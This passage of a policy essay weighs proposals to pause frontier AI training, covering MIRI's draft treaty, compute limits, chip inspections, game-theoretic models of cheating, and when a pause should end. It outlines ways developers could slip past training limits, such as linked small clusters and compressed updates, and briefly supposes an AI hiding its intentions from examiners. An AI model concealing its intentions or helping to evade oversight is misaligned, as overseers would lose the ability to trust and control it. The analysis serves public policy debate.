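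MIRI cites American precedents for controlling private research. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the court could rule. The United States also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996. Cryptography is the closer parallel to AI research, because both consist of mathematics and code that people can develop without rare materials, and the government eventually gave up its controls on cryptography.

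One objection is that officials could not sensibly decide which work to ban. If Patel and Han are right, much of the past gain came from choosing and cleaning text, which a company might do for a translation tool as readily as for a general model. A broad ban would cover a lot of harmless work, some of it on AI safety, while a narrow one would miss an important source of progress.

Another objection is that too many people know how to do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier models. But tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a handful of them could pursue an unusual approach on ordinary computers without anyone noticing. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

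A ban that stopped only large, well-funded teams would still make a difference. If it slowed progress from tenfold to twofold a year, the ability in the earlier example would come within the limit after 8.6 years instead of 2.6. Barnett thinks governments would need restrictions like this to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if large runs matter as much as Gundlach and colleagues believe, but a halt of several years would be hard to sustain with a compute limit alone.

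### Other ways round the limit

A developer could spread one large training run over many small clusters. By MIRI's figures, the largest cluster anyone could keep undeclared would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 800 such clusters, linked over the internet and working together without loss of efficiency, could perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would contain 12,800 H100s, worth about $400 million at 2025 prices, which a state could easily afford but most criminals could not.

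The draft forbids owners to link small clusters in this way, but the ban depends on catching violators. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might disguise it. AI companies also continue to publish better methods for training across distant sites.

Developers could instead improve an existing model. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, a single new post-training technique usually adds as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training compute. Applied to one of the largest models, such a technique could produce a model stronger than any now in use, without a large training run. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would block techniques that need a lot of compute. But nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, and that much compute can train a model with 100 billion weights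 on 17 billion more tokens. The risk is greatest for models whose weights are public, because inspectors could watch the companies that hold the weights of other models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more compute at inference. One estimate equates the benefit of the first reasoning models to that of about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Barnett hopes that dangerous amounts of inference would need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This looks doubtful for some harms. In one study that Scher cites, language models found working ways to break into software for about $24 each.

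### Existing models that do AI research

MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement has held up poorly, since METR found that by October 2026 AI had probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic.

By MIRI's reasoning, once a model can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, a halt would require governments to control inference as well as training. Chips would have to run only approved models, or inspectors would have to detect when someone was using a model for AI research. Either measure would have to cover even small clusters able to run the model.

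Small clusters matter because they could both run AI researchers and test their ideas. One H100 could run about ten AI researchers based on a model of 100 billion weights, by the rough estimate used earlier for automated alignment research. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could use eight to run about 80 researchers and the other eight for experiments. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. The AI researchers might be poor at choosing what to try, as METR's tests of judgement suggest. But much of the work on training data consists of trying many variations and measuring the results, which is the kind of research AI can most easily take over.

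The draft's ban on research would make this illegal. To detect violations, however, the draft relies heavily on interviewing human researchers and tracking where they work, which would reveal little about a project that needed only one or two people.

Governments could respond by allowing only models older than a cut-off date. This would be fairly easy to enforce for models that companies keep on their own servers, but very hard for those that anyone has been able to download. It would also take away tools that people already use, which MIRI wanted to avoid. The draft provides for switching off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, but doing this widely would end most use of AI.

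How much unmonitored AI research could achieve depends again on whether better methods need large runs. Ho leans towards thinking a shortage of compute would hold automated research back, but he is far from sure. If he is right, the problem weakens MIRI's proposal without defeating it. But if an agreement signed today copied the draft's permission to run existing models, it would rely on a judgement about models that are now more than a year old.

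### What would happen when the limit was lifted

Even a limit that worked could cause problems when it ended. During a pause, manufacturers may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods, building up unused potential called an overhang. Once the limit ended, developers could use all of it at once and skip the intermediate models that people would otherwise have used to learn how to manage the risks.

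The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the stock of chips kept pace with that trend through a two-year pause, and methods became three times as efficient each year, the first run afterwards could use 25 times as much compute with methods 9 times as efficient. That jump would be equivalent to using 225 times the compute. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point by the same date, but in several steps. An overhang is therefore harmful because dangerous models would arrive suddenly, not necessarily because they would arrive any earlier.

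A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how sudden this might be. It assumes that the stock of compute doubles every six months, and that AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. According to the model, starting the same process after a two-year pause would cut the 18 months to about six and a half. The model also assumes that safety research continues during the pause, and that each year of it reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Both effects depend on assumed numbers, so the model can't establish which would be larger, but it shows that a pause could reduce overall risk even if it creates an overhang.

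History offers some loose parallels. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest explosion ever made. Naval treaties stopped most battleship construction from 1922 to the end of 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day. Biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 resumed more gradually, under strict rules that regulators relaxed in stages as the work proved safer than people had feared.

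None of these cases shows whether the technology ended up further ahead than it would have been without a pause. They do suggest that how a halt ends matters a great deal. The nuclear moratorium collapsed and the naval limits expired, while the biologists' halt was replaced by rules that let research resume gradually.

Supporters of a limit can also plan to end it gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisages raising the limit in steps as signatories meet agreed conditions. If signatories raised it tenfold a year, for example, the limit would go from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in three years, and researchers could study each new group of models before the next increase. Finke warns against relying only on a fixed expiry date, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race.

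Governments could also keep the overhang small. Under MIRI's draft, the governing council could cap the yearly production of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Chips typically last only a few years, so such a cap would soon affect the total number. The ban on research would slow improvements in methods and chip designs. A production cap would also leave fewer chips for running existing models, so AI services would be slower or more expensive for the public. MIRI considered destroying the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but did not think the extra safety was clearly worth the loss.

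The compute limit can be lifted gradually only if the agreement holds until the end. If a major power withdrew, nobody could make it scale up its training runs in steps, and it could use every chip and method it had accumulated. A cap on chip production would still help in that case, because the country would have accumulated fewer chips.

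## Whether rival companies and countries would stop too

A developer that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to catch up. Within months the most capable model might belong to a company or country that worries less about the danger, and the world would be no safer. A government can prevent this among its own companies by passing a law and punishing whoever breaks it. Nobody can enforce such a law on the United States or China, so each would have to find it worthwhile to keep an agreement to pause.

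### Why each country would rather race

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan describes the problem as a small game. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at another 4, and the two share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets

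0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

The same arithmetic gives one country's payoff in the other three cases.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The country does better by advancing, whether its rival advances or pauses. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

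Inspections change this by making cheating less attractive. Suppose a country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, leaving the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than the 2.5 from complying once q exceeds about 32%. Inspectors who caught one cheat in three would therefore give both countries a reason to comply.

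That requirement is surprisingly low, but meeting it only removes the temptation to cheat. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would still succeed two times in three. And two countries that each expected the other to race would still race, however good the inspectors were.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. With the other values unchanged, a government that put the chance of catastrophe from its own secret advance above 34% would rather stay paused, even with no inspectors. Katja Grace and Aaron Scher have this situation in mind when they argue that nobody gains by winning a race to a misaligned superintelligence. But such a government would still race if it expected its rival to, so it would want some way to check what its rival was doing.

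### What an American pause alone would buy

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause agreed between the United States and China, but not enforced elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

Newer estimates of the Chinese lag range from about three to seven months. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka compared open models, whose weights are published, with the best closed models available to the public, using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months, which is a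 judgement made for a scenario rather than a measurement.

Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures measure how long ago the leading closed models performed as well as the best open models do now. They cover only released models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so China may be further behind than these figures indicate, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good ones.

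A lag of six months also doesn't mean that a rival would need six months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Part of the follower's progress comes from copying, for example by reading the leader's papers or training on the outputs of its models. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to do more of the work itself. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the leader stays ahead for its original lead multiplied by

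(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the progress, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts a year. If the follower copies nothing, six months is all the leader gets.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress comes from copying. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of about a year to get a figure of 81%. The model therefore shows how a year could be possible, but it is not independent evidence that the United States has a year.

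How much a one-year pause by the leader alone would help depends on what happens when the leader finishes. Gan's scenario assumes a very dangerous technology. If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, a 12-month pause by the leader for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 29%. If the follower carries on to the same level, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

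Slowing down without stopping can raise the risk of catastrophe. One rule in the model requires the leader's researchers to use AI that is some months old, much like the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law. When Gan ignores the follower, the rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the follower racing, the rule raises the world's chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because the follower draws closer just when the models are most dangerous. These percentages come from assumed inputs, but they are a good reason not to judge a domestic rule by its domestic effect alone.

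### How inspectors would find the chips

An agreement would let each country check that the other had stopped. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters above the 16-H100 threshold would have to move them to sites open to inspectors and then use them remotely. Nobody could move chips without permission, and even broken chips would count until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

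Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites:

| Clusters larger than | Authorities should have found them by |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the draft's text, which allows only 120 days for all of them. The slower schedule seems more realistic. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can pick out the building, the heat and the power lines. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Police would depend on sales records, tips and undercover purchases to find a group that small.

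MIRI concedes that governments probably can't monitor clusters this small reliably, but one would take two years to reach the banned level, so missing one matters little. It would be more worrying if a government hid many of them, or one larger site. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these, 1% of the lower figure, could reach the banned level in 12 days.

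At the declared sites, inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI compares this to the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to under the START nuclear treaty. Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to monitor because the draft gives foreign inspectors less access to them. Governments would probably insist on this limit, but it would also make those sites the safest places for a secret project.

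### Telling training from inference

Since people could keep using existing models, inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, an approach that MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines in more detail.

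When several groups of chips train a model of 100 billion weights together, the simplest method is for each group to send the others a correction for every weight after each step. At two bytes per weight, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take about six months to send over a link of 100 kilobits a second. The same link could still carry about 3,000 tokens of text a second to users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments could securely install bandwidth limits this tight with a year's preparation.

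Developers would look for ways around such a limit. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold by compressing the corrections and sending them less often, what would have taken six months would take about four and a half hours. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside one group. Much of post-training consists of generating and scoring answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. This would probably work, though it is unclear whether they could keep hidden messages below 1% of the traffic. They could regularly wipe the chips' memory so that nobody can save a partly trained model, but that may be impractical because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory on a server rack.

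Most of this equipment does not exist yet. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips with a tamper-proof cap on FLOP or a licence that owners must renew, but accept that these are not ready. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, but it is a working draft whose author invites engineers to find mistakes. Scher and colleagues think chips that can resist tampering by a capable government are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or check that the chips were switched off.

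Researchers at Oxford are fairly hopeful that agreements could be verified. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics and still finds workable ways to check several kinds of agreement. Verification looks most promising for rules about computing. Inspecting the models themselves would be much harder because even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

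### Checking what researchers are doing

The draft's ban on research into better methods would be the hardest part to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do such work, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations that had once done AI research. Officials from a researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent mistreatment, but few people would admit to a secret state project with those officials in the room.

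Whistleblowers might tell inspectors more. The draft would forbid governments from punishing them and offer them and their families asylum abroad. People working on a secret project may fear superintelligence as much as anyone, and a large project needs many of them, though a small one could choose its staff for loyalty.

If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. But both the United States and China would have to agree to each inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has tougher rules, since an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. A refusal by either country would at least look suspicious, and each would still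 have its spies and satellites.

### What arms-control inspections achieved

Inspectors have done well at checking what governments declared. They made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START nuclear arms treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production sites, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

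Undeclared activity is harder to detect. Intelligence from member states helped the agency uncover Iran's secret enrichment and prompted it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which joined it in the 1970s, ran a large secret programme for years. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

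Experience with arms control gives fairly good grounds for thinking that two hostile governments could check a limit on large training runs, because big data centres resemble missile bases. It gives much weaker grounds for thinking they could check a ban on research into methods, which is more like biology. It also suggests that limits should apply to activities inspectors can detect. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear explosions because other countries had trouble detecting them.

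There may be little time to respond to a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. It would need more than a year and a half to match the largest training runs of 2025, giving an inspector or a spy plenty of time to notice. How quickly the other country had to respond would depend on how much compute a dangerous model needed.

### Why the time to respond would shrink

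Gan's main result is that the longer a pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond if the follower cheats. In his example, both countries freeze their models for 36 months and continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. If the follower started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started after a year, the extra chips would cut this to 8.6 months, and if it started after two years, to 5.7 months.

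When there is less time to catch a cheat, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same one-in-three chance. Gan measures their effort by m, the average number of discoveries a month they would make if someone were cheating. Over w months, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383. But each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and won't spend more than that on inspections. Gan assumes that inspections cost 27m, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least

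0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The response time falls below this level after 18.9 months. From then on, the inspections needed to deter cheating would burden each country more than the agreement would benefit it.

The 18.9-month figure assumes that a country can restart the moment it finds cheating, that the leader's own cheating would always take 12 months to succeed, and that the two countries have equal stakes. It is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last, and changing one input at a time gives very different results.

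| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

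Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A country gains from cheating in the game only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to launch an attack.

The threat to restart can also fail, because a rival may not believe it from a government that fears AI enough to sign a pause. Gan's game assumes milder dangers than his simulation does. When he uses the simulation's 80% chance of catastrophe from a race in the game, the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart, at least until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Under that assumption, the agreement holds only between about months 6 and 10.

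The general trend is more certain than any of these dates: a long pause needs better inspections in its third year than in its first, unless the stock of chips stops growing. MIRI's optional cap on chip production would therefore help keep the agreement stable, as well as making its end less abrupt.

### Countries that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would leave every other country free to continue developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect most to join, because members could buy AI chips and outsiders normally could not. The threat of losing access to chips is somewhat credible because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of those chips. China has begun to build its own supply chain, but few other countries could do so soon.

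Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China claims it as its territory. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest handling chip inspections the same way.

If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, the draft provides for sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

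Threats of this kind are plausible against a small state with one large data centre, but much less so against a nuclear power. The draft says that members would not treat a measured strike as a provocation, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting one on its own soil. If either cheated, the main penalty would be that the other resumed work. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which each country can permanently switch off the other's chips, but neither is likely to want a rival to have that power over its economy.

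### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When the heads of American AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed it. According to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier*, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook", and its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Beijing may have been reacting more to Amodei's reasons than to the idea of slowing down, since his essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world.

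After a summit that month, the United States nonetheless announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. In early October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government would propose a joint warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

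Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a limit on training, a count of chips or any inspections. Their discussions so far resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, well before any negotiation of limits. In mid-2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. There are some signs of change in China, though it has not offered to let American inspectors into its data centres. An essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that runaway AI progress could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

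### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Some people would object to a pause even if both governments wanted one. On the New York Times panel in November, Dan Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so governments now needed "a more blunt intervention". Constantin reports that Hendrycks would stop the biggest training runs indefinitely. Companies could still sell access to existing models and train narrow ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak said only a surveillance state could enforce this ban.

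The objection seems exaggerated for a ban this narrow. The biggest training runs take place in a limited number of enormous buildings owned by a few companies. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant without monitoring the people who use the electricity.

Hodak's objection is much stronger against MIRI's draft. To enforce the draft, governments would have to look for computing clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard, follow the careers of AI researchers and punish people for teaching or publishing forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments would be watching a profession rather than the whole population. If better methods kept lowering the compute needed for a dangerous model, they would have to watch more people the longer the halt lasted.

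Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that a race would be worse. On the present path, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control of it. If it obeyed them, they might gain military and economic power that nobody could challenge. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control such a system. In the meantime, governments could limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and publishing what they do.

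The reply is convincing about superintelligence itself, because a legislature can abolish a register of chips but might have no way to remove the owner of an obedient superintelligence. It is less convincing if progress is slower, or if several competing companies reach each new level of capability within months of one another, since power would then be less concentrated than Scher and colleagues fear.

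MIRI's proposed agreement would also concentrate power. At first, only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, each with a veto, and they could keep other countries off it. China's government would gain an internationally approved reason to track its scientists, and democratic governments would gain powers they might be slow to give up. Inspectors could enforce a higher compute limit by checking only large data centres, so governments could avoid most of the surveillance of individuals. But a higher limit would also allow more capable models, and so more of the risk that MIRI's low limit is meant to avoid.

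## Whether a pause would end at the right time

Even a pause that every country observed could end at the wrong time. Some people fear that governments would lift it before researchers had learned much. Others fear that governments would never lift it, because nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe and more and more groups would want to keep the ban. Guarding against one of these outcomes makes the other more likely, since terms that make a pause hard to lift early also make it hard to lift once the danger has passed.

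### Why a pause might end too soon

Scher and colleagues plan for a halt lasting decades, though they don't claim to know that alignment research would take that long. Experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and even if someone found a solution, it would be hard to be confident that it worked. An agreement designed to last decades can still end early if alignment turns out to be easy. Scher and colleagues also think governments would want at least several years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power, even if alignment took less time.

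They write that a pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. In the earlier example, where research reduces a 20% risk by a tenth each year, the risk would fall to about 12% after five years and 2.4% after twenty. Nobody knows the real rate, and progress might come in jumps. Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* that securing models against theft could take years and that nobody can schedule breakthroughs in alignment, so even decades might not be long enough.

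A pause might also end because a member left. Finke examined eight international regimes, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found that none sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for members that want to leave early. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Japan's notice of withdrawal in 1934 ended the Washington Naval Treaty two years later. Governments would probably find an AI pause harder to keep than most treaties, because their views of AI change quickly and they would be giving up a lot of money.

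Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might not last as long as it should. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the agreement so that they could build superintelligence themselves. The pause could then end even if researchers had learned little.

### Why a pause might never end

Matthew Barnett, the Mechanize co-founder who favours acceleration, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause could last too long. He estimated, without calculating it, a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years.

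He described three ways it could happen. Governments could pass a lasting ban, as many have for human cloning. They could write rules so strict that hardly anyone could meet them. Americans can legally build nuclear power stations, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Or governments could keep extending a pause they had meant to be short.

His example of the third is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power and shut down its oldest reactors, which never restarted. That summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

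Barnett expects a temporary AI pause to go the same way by default. He doubts that developers could prove their systems safe within decades if governments demanded it, because an AI system might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. He also expects people who fear losing their jobs, or who are attached to the status quo, to campaign to keep the ban. The longer the ban lasted, the more governments would fear the jump in capability that lifting it would allow.

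The German case is weaker evidence than it appears. In 2002 an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's coalition had postponed the closures only months before the accident. The moratorium therefore revived a policy that already had wide support. Opponents of AI have no such law to revive, though they are already a broad coalition with several reasons for wanting a ban.

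Barnett thought a pause would do less good and more harm the longer it lasted. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips about ten times more expensive, progress in hardware could cancel the increase within roughly a decade. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggested that people might eventually train human-level AI with only 10^24 FLOP, the same as MIRI's limit. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He pointed out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and that a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does.

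This partly undermines his first claim, because a pause that nobody could enforce would not last. Barnett accepts that readers may take the point either as a doubt that an indefinite pause is feasible or as a warning about the harm of attempting one. A ban could also fail only in part, and continue to restrain law-abiding companies long after it could no longer stop a determined government. The companies would then be held back for too long, even though the pause had stopped working too soon to keep everyone safe.

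### Whether investment would return

wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause now would probably mean superintelligence is never built, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. According to the essay, AI progress depends on computation getting cheaper, which happens slowly, and on rising investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and investors would leave, so progress would depend only on the slow improvement in chips.

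The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate they become 100 times larger in less than three years. If spending stayed flat and the price of computation halved every two to three years, the same growth would still happen, but it would take 13 to 20 years.

The estimate also leaves out better methods. If these kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year after the pause began, then together with cheaper chips they would give an equivalent gain in three to four years. But methods might improve more slowly without larger training runs, so the delay could fall anywhere between this figure and the earlier estimate.

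The AI investment boom may not last. Krugman (2026), in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, predicts that companies will postpone or cancel many of their announced projects because lenders are losing confidence and the public is hostile. If he is right, AI investment is as fragile as wolajacy fears, but companies could lose it even without a pause.

Companies would also still have products to sell during a halt to training. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how one company could pause alone and move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would resume training if its pause did not lead others to stop. It would then still have revenue and skilled staff, though investors who had paid for much larger models might leave.

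Three weeks before wolajacy's essay appeared, Katja Grace had answered the general worry that a stopped technology would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of this, and compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She says people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She also objects that people who worry about this treat future people as much less able to act than we are. She admits that the opposing view seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

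Grace's argument works well against the idea that people would forget. But nobody forgot the value of a Moon landing, and still no one has walked on the Moon since 1972, because the governments that could pay for it had other priorities. Unlike a Moon landing, AI can earn money, which gives private investors a reason to return. Grace's reply is less effective against Barnett, since the Germans who closed their reactors knew what reactors could do. He might add that decades under a ban would change what people wanted, just as he thinks communist rule still affects how East Germans vote.

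### Who would decide that the danger had passed

The main proposals differ in what they require before training resumes and in who can stop it from resuming. PauseAI (2024) asks for the strongest assurance, a guarantee of safety.

| Proposal | What must happen first | Who would judge | Who could block an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public support | Not specified | Not specified |
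| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety; strong democratic control | An international agency that approves training runs | The agency |
| Scher and colleagues | A record of success in alignment; consensus that the methods work; controls on misuse; a monitored global project | The US and Chinese governments | Either government |
| Finke | Conditions that a new organisation writes during the first five years | The organisation proposes; the members accept or refuse | Nobody alone, if members cannot agree to continue |

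PauseAI accepts the outcome that Barnett fears. Its proposal says that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. The proposal does not explain how the agency would measure safety or democratic control. A literal guarantee seems out of reach for any complex system, so a lot would depend on how much doubt the agency tolerated.

Scher and colleagues list softer conditions. They want the alignment field to have solved related problems for years, and they leave governments free to add requirements on matters such as unemployment. But these conditions appear only in their discussion, not in the draft treaty, which has no end date. The United States and China could therefore keep the limit after researchers had met every condition, or raise it before they had met any. Other members could attend a review conference every three years, but could vote on the result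 only if they joined the governing council.

The draft also makes leaving hard. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large computing clusters, and it could still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving. These terms would protect against the pause ending too early if members could enforce them against a major power.

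Finke recommends a first phase of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the ozone treaty of 1985, whose members first committed to research and left binding limits for later. Finke would reverse that order and set limits first and exit conditions later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

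A country could withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so members would have some warning if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

What happens when governments disagree may matter more than the conditions. Suppose that after five years the United States and China each have a 50% chance of wanting the halt to continue, and decide independently. The halt would have a 75% chance of continuing under MIRI's draft, which ends it only if both governments want it to end, but a 25% chance under Finke's plan, which continues it only if both want it to continue. Finke also imagines all of NATO as members, so more than thirty governments might have to agree to continue the halt, although he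 suggests that a smaller group could decide for the rest.

None of the conditions Finke graded scored well on every criterion. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but does not track the danger. Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope, tracks the danger best but is harder to verify. Companies would try to pass any test even if their systems were unsafe, while opponents of AI might try to make them fail it. If the condition were a period without AI incidents, someone could cause an incident to prolong the pause. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors.

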